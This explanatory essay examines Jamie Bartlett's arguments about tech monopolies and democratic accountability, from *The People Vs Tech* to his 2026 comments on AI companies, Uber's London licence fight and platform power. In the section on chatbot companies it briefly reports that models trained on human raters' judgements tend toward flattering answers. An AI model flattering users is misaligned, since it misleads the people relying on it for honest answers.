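# Jamie Bartlett on tech monopolies, corporate power and democratic accountability

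## Who Jamie Bartlett is and what he argues about technology and democracy

Jamie Bartlett is a British writer and broadcaster on technology and politics. In *The People Vs Tech* (2018) he argued that a few digital companies were gaining power faster than democratic governments could control it. Most of these companies run platforms. In *An Introduction to Online Platforms and Their Role in the Digital Transformation*, the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, defines an online platform as a digital service through which two or more separate but interdependent groups of users interact. Uber, for example, connects passengers with drivers. When one firm controls a market it has a monopoly, and when a few firms share control they form an oligopoly. Bartlett's concern with such firms is democratic accountability, the ability of citizens, through elected governments, courts and regulators,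 to question, constrain and correct those who hold power.

### Career

Bartlett came to the subject as a researcher. He first worked for the aid agency Islamic Relief, with fieldwork in Pakistan and Bangladesh, and joined the London think tank Demos in 2008. There he founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, which combines automated collection of online data with statistics and social science, according to *Jamie Bartlett*, a speaker profile from the Association of British Insurers. He studied radical political movements and their use of social media, and wrote a report with Sir David Omand on how the police and security services use intelligence from the internet. He then wrote two books about people on the margins, *The Dark Net* (2014) on internet subcultures and *Radicals* (2017) on political outsiders.

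In *The People Vs Tech*, Bartlett recalls that he began at Demos by writing pamphlets on how digital technology would revive a tired political system. His optimism turned to realism, then to nervousness, and by 2018 he was close to "mild panic".

By then the BBC had broadcast his two-part television series, *Secrets of Silicon Valley* (2017). In the first episode he visited Uber's offices in San Francisco, then went to Hyderabad, where he reported that falling earnings had driven some Uber drivers to suicide. He also rode in a truck that drove itself for more than a hundred miles, and asked what automation would do to millions of jobs. The second episode covered Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Bartlett interviewed a member of its digital team and the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that had used personal data to target voters on Facebook.

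*The People Vs Tech* came out the following year. It won the 2019 Transmission Prize and was longlisted for that year's Orwell Prize for Political Writing, according to Penguin's page for the book. Bartlett then made *The Missing Cryptoqueen*, a BBC podcast about the OneCoin cryptocurrency fraud. His latest book, *How to Talk to AI (And How Not To)*, appeared in April 2026. The DO Lectures' biographical note, *Jamie Bartlett* (2026), describes it as a practical and sceptical guide to staying sharp when machines answer almost anything with confidence. Penguin's description mentions users who have fallen into conspiracy theories and delusions, and promises help against "new powers of manipulation and control". That description emphasises the individual user, whereas *The People Vs Tech* emphasised the political system.

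### Two systems from different eras

Bartlett uses "technology" to mean social media, big data, mobile devices and artificial intelligence. He excludes other technologies such as the lathe, the power-loom and the MRI scanner. He uses "democracy" to mean modern liberal representative democracy in mature Western countries, with periodic elections, organised parties, an effective bureaucracy, individual rights, a free press and citizens who believe in compromise and informed debate.

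Bartlett argues that digital technology and democracy do not fit together. Democratic institutions developed in an age of nation-states, hierarchies, deference and industrial economies. He describes digital technology as unconstrained by geography, decentralised, data-driven, exponentially growing and subject to network effects, meaning a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Nobody designed democracy for these conditions, and he says this is no one's fault, "not even Mark Zuckerberg's".

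Britain has election rules for broadcast adverts and leaflets, and regulators can inspect them. In an interview, Culture Trip's *'The People vs Tech'*, Bartlett complained that online adverts had escaped equivalent scrutiny, although campaigns now depended on them. Rules designed for leaflets that everyone in a district receives work poorly for messages that only a few selected people see. In a talk at the London School of Economics, he compared technology and democracy to colliding tectonic plates. According to Bektimirova, a student who reported the talk, he concluded that reforming technology was half the struggle and reforming democracy the other half.

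Some internet pioneers noticed the same mismatch and welcomed it. In his 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, John Perry Barlow told governments that their concepts of property, expression and identity were based on matter, and that cyberspace had none. Bartlett replies that democracy is based on matter, because it governs people who live in particular places, under laws that someone has to enforce there.

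Bartlett concedes that digital technology has, on balance, made people better informed and wealthier, and in some ways happier, and that it has given a platform to groups that previously went unheard. He wants democracies to stay ahead of Russia and China in developing it. He says the people he has met who build it are rarely evil, and that most sincerely believe their work sets people free. He considers this sincerity a danger in itself, and compares them to the French revolutionaries who tried to construct a society from abstract principles. He also holds users partly responsible, and told Culture Trip that the public had collectively built the "mega monopolies" through its own choices.

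### The six pillars

Bartlett names six pillars that make democracy workable: active citizens, a shared culture, free elections, stakeholder equality, a competitive economy together with civic freedom, and trust in authority. He gives each a chapter and describes a different threat to it.

Active citizens are alert people who can make moral judgements for themselves. The threat to them starts with advertising, which at the time brought in about 90 per cent of Facebook's and Google's revenue. A platform offers its service for free, records what users do, uses that record to predict what they will respond to, and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. The firm profits from holding users' attention because the longer they stay, the more data it collects and the more adverts it shows. Bartlett describes how firms test colours, images and fonts on millions of users, and how notifications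 exploit people's attraction to rewards that come at irregular intervals. An app recorded him picking up his phone an average of 77 times a day.

Bartlett fears that, over time, people will hand over their judgement as well as their attention. Seidler (2018), in *Book Review*, summarises this as a "moral singularity", in which people leave moral and political reasoning to machines. Bartlett's example is iSideWith, an app that five million people consulted about how to vote. *Review of “The People Vs Tech”*, an academic review from Saddleback College in California, objects that he simply assumes they followed its advice. The objection is fair, because the number of users does not show how many votes changed.

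A shared culture requires agreed facts, a common identity and a spirit of compromise. Information overload undermines these because people who face more claims than they can check tend to react fast and emotionally, seek out others with the same grievance, and form what Bartlett calls tribes. He accepts that these are old human weaknesses but, as Seidler reports, he accuses technology companies of building them into the way they make money. Newspapers have always sold outrage too, but they are legally responsible for what they print, a difference Bartlett stresses in a passage quoted by Walker (2019) in *The Era of Manipulation*. The Saddleback reviewer points out that Bartlett counts Black Lives Matter among the new tribes, allows that such groups can do good, and then concludes that tribalism magnifies "small differences". Racial injustice is not a small difference, and a theory of tribalism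 needs a way to tell manufactured grievances from real ones.

Elections, the third pillar, must be free and fair, and voters must also trust them. Bartlett worries most about campaigns that send each voter a separate message. If voters see different promises, they have no common campaign to argue about and will find it harder to hold the winner to anything. Dublin Review of Books' *Reclaiming Democracy* (2018) adds that a campaign with richer backers and better data gains an advantage over one with better ideas. Bektimirova reports that Bartlett, speaking at the LSE, denied that Cambridge Analytica had a magical weapon and was worried because its methods were standard practice. This makes his case stronger, because it no longer depends on proof that targeting decided the 2016 election. Seidler still doubts that anything fundamental has changed, since personalised advertising is much older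 than social media.

Stakeholder equality means manageable inequality and a large middle class. Bartlett expected artificial intelligence to eliminate many "routine cognitive" jobs, the office work on which much of that class depends. Owners do not have to share profits with machines, so unions would lose bargaining power and income would shift from wages to the owners of capital. In a more unequal society people would trust one another less, and the rich would live apart from everyone else. Beer, in *The People Vs Tech by Jamie Bartlett*, considers growing inequality the book's central concern.

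Trust in authority, the sixth pillar, requires a state that can enforce the people's will and remains answerable to them. Bartlett sees crypto-anarchy as the threat to this trust. The movement hopes to weaken the state through encryption and currencies such as Bitcoin that no government controls. Its followers want technology, rather than elected governments, to determine what rights people have. Bartlett answers that a democracy must sometimes coerce people, because otherwise it could not carry out laws that a majority has chosen or protect anyone's basic rights. He would keep some of the movement's tools, and suggests using blockchains, which are shared, tamper-resistant ledgers, for medical records.

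### Why monopoly is a political problem

The fifth pillar combines a competitive economy with an independent civil society, meaning the associations, charities, campaign groups and other bodies outside government and business. Bartlett lists the two together in his introduction without explaining why, but his chapter on monopoly suggests a reason. In an extract from it, *Here’s the real danger that Facebook, Google and the other tech monopolies…* (2018), he writes that the danger goes beyond prices to the concentration of power, data and "control over the public space".

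Bartlett argues, roughly, that a dominant firm has money for lobbying and for grants to think tanks and universities. If it runs a large platform, it also owns and sets the rules for the place where citizens and campaigners meet and argue. The people best placed to criticise the firm may then rely on it for funds or an audience. On this reading, competition protects civil society because critics with several funders and several places to speak can risk offending one of them. Bartlett thinks such firms end up influencing what the public takes for granted, including the mix of counterculture and free-market belief known as the Californian Ideology.

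Bartlett's test is broader than the one the law applies. Antitrust law (called competition law in Britain and the EU) is directed against monopolies and anti-competitive conduct. In the United States, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, a company may lawfully have a monopoly and charge high prices. It breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. A firm could therefore win its market with a better product, charge its users nothing, stay within the law and still be a threat by Bartlett's test.

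Bartlett is less careful about which firms he includes. He describes Google, Facebook, Uber, Airbnb, Amazon, Twitter, Instagram and Spotify as monopolies or oligopolies in their fields. This list counts Instagram separately, although Facebook already owned it, and includes Spotify, a music service that does not control public debate as a search engine or a social network might. If the objection to monopoly is political, he needs to show that each firm has political power.

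### The shell democracy

Bartlett fears "a shell democracy run by smart machines" and by a new elite of technocrats, people who govern by technical expertise, whom he describes as "progressive" but authoritarian. He does not expect a repeat of the 1930s. The word "shell" implies that elections and parliaments would survive while the real decisions were made elsewhere, without anyone having to seize power. Bartlett writes that many people would prefer this arrangement because it would probably give them more prosperity and security than they have now.

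The introduction does not spell out what is wrong with a system that most people would want, but the pillars suggest an answer. Citizens who had given up the habit of judgement, and whose parliament no longer controlled much, might be satisfied with their government for years and then find that they had no means of removing it or changing course.

The Saddleback reviewer cites Bartlett's forecast of a shell democracy as speculation without proof. It is imprecise. Bartlett opens his introduction by giving the contest between technology and democracy a "few years", then gives it "a generation or two" two paragraphs later, and he attaches no probability to the outcome. The forecast works better as a warning about where democracy is heading, and his claims about advertising, elections and monopoly do not depend on it.

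### Whether the theory holds together

The journalism scholar Emily Bell, who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, placed Bartlett among the many male technology writers who pass "from techno-optimist to techno-sceptic to techno-panicker", a line the Saddleback reviewer quotes. The description is accurate, and Bartlett says much the same of himself. But it does not show that he is wrong, since a writer may have good reasons to change his mind.

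Coherence is a more serious matter, because Bartlett told Culture Trip that he wrote the book to pull many isolated stories about technology into one. Seidler thinks he succeeded, and credits the six pillars with bringing order to a scattered debate. The introduction proposes a single cause, the mismatch between old institutions and new technology. That cause fits election law and cryptocurrency well.

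It fits the other pillars less well. Machines displaced workers long before the internet, and the standard example is the power loom, which Bartlett excludes from his definition of technology. He gives two different accounts of monopoly. In the introduction, he says that democracy has defeated plenty of greedy multinationals and that his book is not another complaint about them. In the chapter extract, he calls tech "just the latest vehicle" by which very rich people buy influence and avoid regulation. If the second account is right, the cause is old, and Seidler has reason to regret that the book contains so little about capitalism. Seidler also wonders whether populism is a reaction to years of rising inequality, which technology has only made more visible.

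Bartlett's description of digital technology also contains a tension, because he calls it both decentralised and subject to network effects, which tend to gather users around one service. He fears that crypto-anarchy will scatter power beyond the reach of the state and that monopoly will concentrate it in a few companies. Both could happen at once, and with either, elected governments would lose control of important decisions. The six threats therefore share a result more than a cause. Evidence that Google is too powerful does not show that Bitcoin is dangerous, and a law that dealt with one would not address the other.

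## How platforms and AI companies become dominant

In his chapter "The Everything Monopoly", Bartlett argues that a firm that dominates one digital market can extend its power into many others. According to Seidler, the chapter also discusses how hard it is to decide whether a technology firm is a monopoly. Regulators normally look for high prices, but Google and Facebook charge their users nothing.

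### Free services and the advertising model

Advertisers, rather than users, pay for these platforms, an arrangement that an essay in the magazine Prospect called "surveillance capitalism" in early 2018. A dominant platform can therefore exploit its position without charging its users, by raising the price of adverts, showing more of them or collecting more data. If a shoe company passes the cost of its search adverts on to customers, they help pay for the search engine when they buy shoes.

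Bartlett describes how Facebook tracks what its own users do and, in 2018, also had partnerships with data brokers, firms that compile and sell personal records. One broker, Acxiom, held thousands of details on each of more than 500 million consumers, such as their height, politics, health worries and holidays. Only the data Facebook collects by tracking its own users gives it much of a data advantage, a lead that comes from holding user data rivals cannot obtain. A rival with enough money could also do business with Acxiom, but it could not buy the record of everything two billion people had clicked on Facebook.

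Bartlett expected the supply of data to keep growing. Google was sending its Street View photographers into shops, offices and museums, and he forecast 50 billion internet-connected devices by 2020, including fridges, clothes and dolls. The forecast was far too high, although homes and cars filled up with connected devices.

### Why users gather on one service

A search engine is expensive to build but costs very little to provide to one more person, so the average cost per user falls as more people use it. The Tony Blair Institute (2018) treats these economies of scale, together with network effects, as the key to the economics of internet firms. Both tend to create a winner-take-all market, in which the leading firm gets most of the customers and profit.

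Simple arithmetic, which is not Bartlett's, illustrates the network effect. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each user can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten users make 45 possible pairs and 100 users make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in users produces a 110-fold increase in pairs.

If a regulator then split the network of 100 into two unconnected networks of 50, each would have 1,225 possible pairs. The total would be 2,450, less than half the original number. This is probably part of why Bartlett called break-ups misguided. Seidler reports that Bartlett thought these companies could provide their benefits only as single entities.

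The formula exaggerates, because most people want to reach a few dozen friends and colleagues and do not care about the other possible pairs of users. A new network could satisfy them if the whole group moved at once, but nobody wants to go first. This also helps to explain why Bartlett holds the public partly responsible for the monopolies. Each person sensibly joins the service their friends already use, and these choices together make one firm dominant, although nobody intended that.

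Network effects vary a good deal among the eight companies that Bartlett lists as monopolies or oligopolies. Facebook is the clearest example of them. An Uber passenger gains from more drivers nearby, but a driver in Manchester is no use to a passenger in London, and many drivers keep two or three ride-hailing apps open. A Spotify subscriber gains little when a stranger subscribes.

Other writers have stretched the theory in the same way. Eight of the world's most valuable companies in 2017 were technology businesses, and an essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the dominance of all eight to network effects and Zipf's law, which it sums up as "winner takes nearly all". One of the eight was Samsung, which mainly sells hardware. Under Zipf's law, the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third is a third as big, and so on. In a market of ten firms that followed this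 pattern exactly, the leader would have about 34 per cent, which is a big lead, but it would need some further advantage to take nearly everything.

### What more data is worth

Data is the usual explanation for how platforms and AI companies become dominant. More users produce more data, the data improves the service, and the better service attracts more users. If nothing slows this loop, a small early lead becomes permanent. The loop runs faster when each new batch of data improves the service more.

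The arithmetic here is again only an illustration, and does not come from Bartlett. The error in an average estimated from n independent observations falls in proportion to 1/√n. If a firm's predictions followed this rule and had an error of 10 per cent with 100 records, the error would be 1 per cent with 10,000 records and 0.1 per cent with a million. Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold, but the first removes nine percentage points and the second removes less than one. Users may therefore not notice the difference between a leader with a million records and a rival with 10,000.

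The curve flattens faster for common searches than for rare ones. Every search engine gets plenty of questions about the weather, but only a few people a year may ask about a rare drug interaction, and the engine with the most users will get the most of those searches. A difference too small for users to notice may also matter to the firm. Bartlett writes that even the smallest improvement can be worth a fortune. If a platform shows a billion adverts and gets one more click per thousand, it gains a million clicks.

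A firm can also gain more by combining different kinds of data than by collecting more of one kind. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that data has become both a critical input and a strategic lever, and that regulators still look for dominance in separate products when they should look across data ecosystems. Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp is an example. Bartlett mentions that Facebook gave the European Commission inaccurate information about matching user data during that deal. Linking a WhatsApp phone number to a Facebook profile adds information that a million more profiles would not. The 1/√n rule does not cover this case, because it applies to more observations of the same thing.

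### Carrying a lead into new markets

In his 2018 chapter, Bartlett warned that the dominant firms would extend their power over "the infrastructure and technologies of the future", including markets that hardly existed at the time. He imagined schools full of Apple's iPads, virtual-reality headsets from Facebook's subsidiary Oculus and coding classes run by Google. A firm with large profits can enter such markets by buying a promising company, as Facebook bought Oculus, or by running a new service at a loss for years, and it can promote the new product to the users it already has.

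The history of computing supports about half of this argument. IBM dominated mainframes in the 1960s, and Microsoft and Intel dominated personal computers from the 1980s. The web created markets that Google, Amazon and Facebook won, and Apple and Google then led in smartphones. Leaders tended to keep their existing markets while other companies won the new ones. Google is the main exception, since it extended its strength in search to mobile phones.

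Keeping an established market is still very valuable. Reviewing Bartlett's book for UnHerd, Ball (2018) thought public anger had already made it harder to call the companies' position unassailable, but he allowed that time might prove Bartlett right. It largely has on market position, as Turner Lee and Wu (2025), in *The Age of Extraction*, still describe a handful of companies as largely controlling digital marketplaces. It was much less certain whether those companies would also control artificial intelligence.

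### The chatbot companies of 2026

In *Can AI really be your friend?*, an episode of Crooked Media's podcast *Pod Save the UK* released on 2 April 2026, Bartlett recalled working on chatbot technology in 2010 and concluding that it was going nowhere. He now thought that about a billion people talked to a machine every week.

A presenter read out a listener's complaint that only the AI industry gains from calling its own triumph inevitable. Bartlett agreed, and turned to who owns the models. He said people already relied on four or five large technology companies for everything. A very powerful AI company could presumably be good at almost anything, and its skill at manipulating data could let it take over almost any industry. The concentration of power could therefore be "even more pronounced" than with existing technology.

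This differs from his 2018 argument. Facebook grew by gathering users and data, whereas the AI company he describes here grows because one model can do many kinds of work. That alone does not create a monopoly, because if five companies sell equally capable models, a law firm can choose among them and competition will hold the price down. His claim depends on only one or two companies being able to make such a model, and he did not explain on the programme why that would be so.

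Network effects do not tie people to a chatbot. It can explain quantum physics equally well whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and leaving ChatGPT does not cut someone off from other people the way leaving Facebook does. Coco Khan, who presents the podcast with Nish Kumar, mentioned in passing that she had switched to Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Bartlett did say that a chatbot's perfect recall of everything users have told it could keep them attached. He was worried about addiction, but a long memory also makes switching harder, because a new chatbot has none of that history.

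Another exchange suggests how quickly a company can lose its lead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just closed its video generator Sora, five months after launching an app for it, and a billion-dollar deal to use Disney's characters had collapsed. Bartlett said he could not tell why. He guessed that Disney might have disliked what people would do with its characters, or that other video models might have become cheaper and easier to use, so that "tying ourselves into one model might be stupid". If the second guess is right, even a famous company with a very large partner could not keep a customer for long.

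Chatbot companies have only partly adopted the platforms' advertising model, and have earned most of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for use. But Bartlett sees a familiar incentive for them to keep people coming back. The companies also train their models on the judgements of human raters, who tend to prefer answers that flatter them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, which gives it another reason to hold people's attention.

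Bartlett also said that many businesses had spent heavily on language models without becoming more productive, because the models made things up and staff had to read long machine-written reports. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that an AI company could take over almost any industry, unless the gains were only delayed. Yet Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue does not measure productivity, but customers evidently found the company's products worth paying for.

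### Small models and their foundations

Bartlett would like people to use smaller, specialised systems. He complained to Crooked Media that people were using the world's most energy-hungry data centres to look up the capital of France. His main example of a better system was a therapy bot. He considers it very dangerous to use ChatGPT as a therapist, but developers could train a specialised bot on thousands of hours of sessions between psychologists and patients, add paywalled research, and impose strict safety rules. Some research, he said, suggested that such bots could be as good as a human therapist, and they might cost very little. He also expected them to hallucinate less, meaning they would produce fewer confident falsehoods.

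Small models could spread power more widely because they need scarce expert data, which clinics have and technology companies mostly lack. But Bartlett added that developers would build these models on top of the big ones. A developer starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which has already learned how language works. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a narrower set of examples.

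When a therapy company rents its base model from OpenAI, OpenAI sets the price and terms. OpenAI can also retire the model or launch its own therapy service. The therapy company is in much the same position as a shop that sells through Amazon and finds Amazon selling the same goods.

Bartlett experienced this dependence on a small scale when he made Jimmy Botlett, a bot that imitates him, for a BBC radio series. He gave a large language model his writing and his friends' and family's descriptions of his personality, and separately trained a synthetic voice. He normally prefers Claude, but said it was harder to customise in this way than ChatGPT. His choice of supplier therefore depended on which features each company had decided to offer.

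Some base models tie their users less closely to the maker. Bartlett's examples of frontier models included Llama, from Facebook's parent company Meta, and developers can download Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A clinic with its own copy of such an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the maker does next, but it still needs somebody to pay for training a better model in a year's time.

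### Whether capital now matters more than data

Bartlett reasonably left OpenAI and Anthropic out of his eight monopolies and oligopolies, since in 2018 OpenAI was a small research organisation and Anthropic did not exist. But their success counts against part of his argument. Google and Facebook had the users, data and money that should have put them ahead of everyone else in the next market, yet these two newcomers became leaders in it.

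The newcomers could do so partly because chatbots needed a different kind of data, enormous amounts of written text. Much of it was on the open web, where OpenAI could collect it as well as Google could. Facebook's records of which photos people liked were not much help. A data advantage in one market may be of little use in another, which is a serious problem for the idea of an everything monopoly.

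Competition has also come from China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed well. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Bartlett had listed Airbnb as a monopolist, but in this market it is a customer. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

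The committee chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, even a free model can be hard to replace. For now, though, these models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for ordinary tasks. The best of them are some months behind the leading American models, but that may not matter to a company that wants help with routine programming.

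In building the leading model, however, money matters more than data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that, to make the best use of a larger computing budget, a developer should increase the model's size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. A model ten times as large therefore needs ten times as much text, and training it takes roughly a hundred times as much computing. Even a company with free access to all the text it wanted would soon face a very large computing bill.

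In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would need about thirteen years to take in that much. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put his company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Few newcomers could sign commitments on this scale. Such commitments also endanger the companies that sign them if revenue stops growing.

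Data still matters for specialised products, as the therapy bots show, and private conversations with users may become valuable in the way Facebook's records were. But a company building a frontier model in 2026 is more likely to run out of computing power than text. Several firms can each raise hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for that power, so AI is more likely to become an oligopoly, with cheaper open-weight models following behind, than a monopoly like that of a social network everyone has already joined.

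The companies of 2018 have a strong position in that oligopoly. Google builds its own frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and Musk said the deal would combine the two firms' data, models, computing and distribution. Other incumbents bought shares in the newcomers. Microsoft, which was not on Bartlett's list, announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court documents obtained by the New York Times in March 2025.

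The documents showed that Google had a stake in Anthropic but no voting rights. The incumbents also have influence over the newcomers because they rent them computers. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships required AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.

The Living Library describes a similar pattern in its summary of Cecilia Rikap's *The Rulers*, a book about how large technology firms control other businesses. Industrial monopolists tried to own every stage of production, but Rikap argues that today's dominant firms do better by coordinating companies they do not own. Amazon and Google fit that description in their dealings with Anthropic. They compete with it, own part of it and sell it computing power, so they can profit from its success even if their own models fall behind.

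## How market power becomes political and cultural influence

Bartlett cares about market power mainly because companies can use it in politics. His best example is from 22 September 2017, when Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence.

### Uber's petition

Transport for London (TfL) had concluded that Uber was not "fit and proper", the test that every minicab operator in London must pass. In *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017), the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, listed TfL's concerns about how Uber reported serious criminal offences and obtained drivers' medical certificates and background checks. TfL also objected to Greyball, software that Uber companies had used abroad to evade police and regulators, according to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), by Brick Court Chambers, where TfL's barristers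 practised.

Tom Elvidge, who ran Uber in Britain, started a Change.org petition called *Save Your Uber in London*. In it, the company said that TfL and the mayor had given in to a small group who wanted to restrict consumer choice, and that more than 40,000 drivers would lose their work. The petition left out the complaint about unreported crimes.

According to Ball, Bartlett recalled that Uber contacted all its London users and that the petition became the fastest-growing in the country that year. Andrews (2017), in *Uber and the corporate capture of e-petitions*, found that Uber had already run similar campaigns in cities from Dallas to Calgary, and in Denmark, Spain and India. The company emailed its customers, sent notifications through the app and put messages on drivers' screens.

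The London petition gained 856,146 supporters. Uber said 3.5 million Londoners relied on it, so even if every supporter was a London customer, about three-quarters of its customers there did not sign. The petition still drew far more people than most campaign groups could hope to reach in a few days.

Bartlett notes that BP has never emailed or phoned him to ask for help with fuel duties, and that the automated checkout at Morrisons has never suggested he tell his MP to lower corporation tax. BP can lobby ministers in private, but it cannot directly contact most of the motorists who buy its petrol. Uber had contact details for every customer and could reach them all at almost no cost through the app they used to book rides.

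Andrews complains that Uber used its drivers and customers as "proxy voters" against regulators who answer to the whole population. This is a little unfair to the people who signed, since passengers are citizens too and may reasonably want cheap rides. The stronger complaint is that Uber told them only its side of the dispute, through a channel that TfL could not use to reply.

### What happened to the licence

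Khan answered the petition by telling customers and drivers that they should be angry with Uber. The company could keep operating while it appealed, so Londoners never lost the service. In June 2018 the Chief Magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, granted Uber a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years. Brick Court Chambers reports that by then Uber had withdrawn its accusation that TfL had "caved in" to special interests, and accepted that the refusal had been entirely justified.

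Arbuthnot said Uber had "tried to whip up public outcry" when it should have accepted blame, according to HuffPost's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London* (2018). Under the new licence, the company had to report criminal allegations to the police, undergo regular independent audits and employ nobody who had helped it evade law enforcement.

TfL refused to renew the licence again in November 2019. A change to Uber's systems had allowed unauthorised drivers to put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers on at least 14,000 trips, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019). Uber appealed again, and in *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), Westminster Magistrates' Court found considerable mishandling but no cover-up. Uber had cut its regulatory breaches from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to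 four in the second quarter of 2020, and the judge, Tanweer Ikram, granted it an 18-month licence. TfL's director of licensing had wanted more time to see whether the improvements would last.

After that, TfL itself licensed Uber, first for 30 months in March 2022, as Engadget reported in *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license* (2022), and then for another 30 in September 2024. The current licence has conditions and lasts until March 2027, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Uber granted fresh operating licence by Transport for London 'with conditions'* (2024).

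TfL did not give way, and it won concessions from Uber. The company changed its management, its software and its dealings with the police, and had to pay nearly £800,000 of TfL's costs from the two appeals. The petition brought Uber little visible benefit, because the magistrates had to decide whether the company was fit to hold a licence, and the number of signatures had no bearing on that. But few regulators of technology companies have TfL's power to withhold permission to operate, and Facebook and Google need no such licence from the mayor.

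### The Californian Ideology and its investors

The reaction of some MPs supports Bartlett's argument better than the petition does. Tom Tugendhat wondered whether Khan would "switch off the Internet" next, and Matt Warman warned that digital businesses would feel unwelcome in London. Bush (2017) replied in the New Statesman that Uber had convinced politicians on the left and right that it was a digital start-up, when it was a minicab firm with an excellent app. Politicians who accept Uber's description of itself will see enforcing ordinary minicab rules as an attack on progress.

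Bartlett traces this way of thinking to the Californian Ideology, which the academics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named in 1995. They thought its mix of counterculture and free markets appealed to people because it offered a way out of old political fights over who gets what. If technology was going to make everyone free and rich, nobody needed to settle how to share the money. People only had to believe in "disruption", the idea that progress comes from smashing old industries and institutions and replacing them with something digital.

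Founders needed money to pursue their ideals, and in Silicon Valley it came from venture capital, which is investment in young companies that may fail or grow enormously. An inventor with a plan to improve the world has to pay Bay Area rents and hire good programmers, so he takes an investor's money and the growth targets and profit margins that come with it. Bartlett calls this bargain a "Faustian pact". *The Disruptors* (2017), the BBC film in which Bartlett visited Uber, covered the same bargain less than seven weeks before TfL's refusal and used Uber as its example of the profits investors hoped for.

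According to Bartlett, the companies kept using the language of liberation after they became rich because it was useful. They presented themselves as rebels while employing huge public relations teams. They talked about equality although, in 2014, only 2 per cent of Facebook's staff were black and fewer than a third were women. Bartlett claims that the worse these companies behave, the more they spend on looking cool, and that this "cannot be a coincidence". But growth could explain both, since a growing company is likely to have more scandals and a bigger publicity budget.

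### From funding ideas to cultural hegemony

Bartlett says technology companies also fund think tanks and, increasingly, academics who write about technology, and he names Google as a significant example. The companies can pay people who already share their views to write more, which gradually shifts the balance of what the public reads without anyone being told what to write. This influence is hard to prove because a grant may change the debate without changing the recipient's opinion.

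Bartlett thinks the products spread the ideology too. He argues that every technology carries assumptions about how the world works, and that radio, for example, helped create the idea of a nation with a single culture and language. In his view, people have learned from using smartphones and web browsers that disruption is liberation and that gadgets mean progress. He accepts that these beliefs are sometimes true.

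The final stage is cultural hegemony, Antonio Gramsci's idea that a group can rule by shaping what everyone else takes for granted. Bartlett saw signs of it across British life. One MP suggested running the National Health Service like Uber, and another proposed Airbnb-style rooms for patients who had to stay overnight. Research by the children's charity NSPCC found that almost half of children wanted a career in technology. People looked to Elon Musk to tackle climate change and Google to tackle ageing, where they might once have looked to the state. When the victory is complete, Bartlett writes, the companies will not need to lobby or buy out competitors, because nobody will be able to imagine a world without them.

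These examples show that technology was fashionable in 2018, but they don't establish hegemony. For that, Bartlett needs evidence that people can no longer think of alternatives, which enthusiasm for a product does not provide. An MP who wants a hospital to copy Uber's booking system may still want Uber to pay more tax, and a child who hopes to be a YouTuber has no settled view of YouTube's owner.

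### Control over information

Six years later he returned to the counterculture in BBC Radio 4's *The Gatekeepers* (2024), an eight-part series about how social media companies came to decide what billions of people see. It starts with a hand-bound book that circulated in hippie communes in the 1960s and inspired the pioneers of social media. These pioneers hoped to connect everybody and free information from the old gatekeepers.

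American law helped the tech companies. *The Persuasion Machine*, the BBC film that followed *The Disruptors*, had already covered Section 230, a 1996 provision under which website owners are not responsible for what other people post on their sites. Companies could therefore carry millions of posts without checking them first. In the mid-2000s, a decision that Bartlett considers momentous turned the social networks into giant advertising companies. His second episode is called "Blitzscaling", a Silicon Valley term for putting speed of growth ahead of almost everything else. Advertising rewarded such growth, and network effects helped it last.

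A company that grows this way soon has to make decisions about people it knows nothing about. In 2016 Instagram stopped showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm choose what to show, based on each person's searches, likes and other activity. Ian Russell believes the change may have altered the course of his daughter Molly's life. She died at 14, and in 2022 a London coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death.

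Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts to remove, made the companies' power visible. Twitter and then Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, a few days after the riot at the US Capitol, while he was still president. Bartlett interviewed the Twitter employees responsible for the ban. American voters had no say in choosing those employees.

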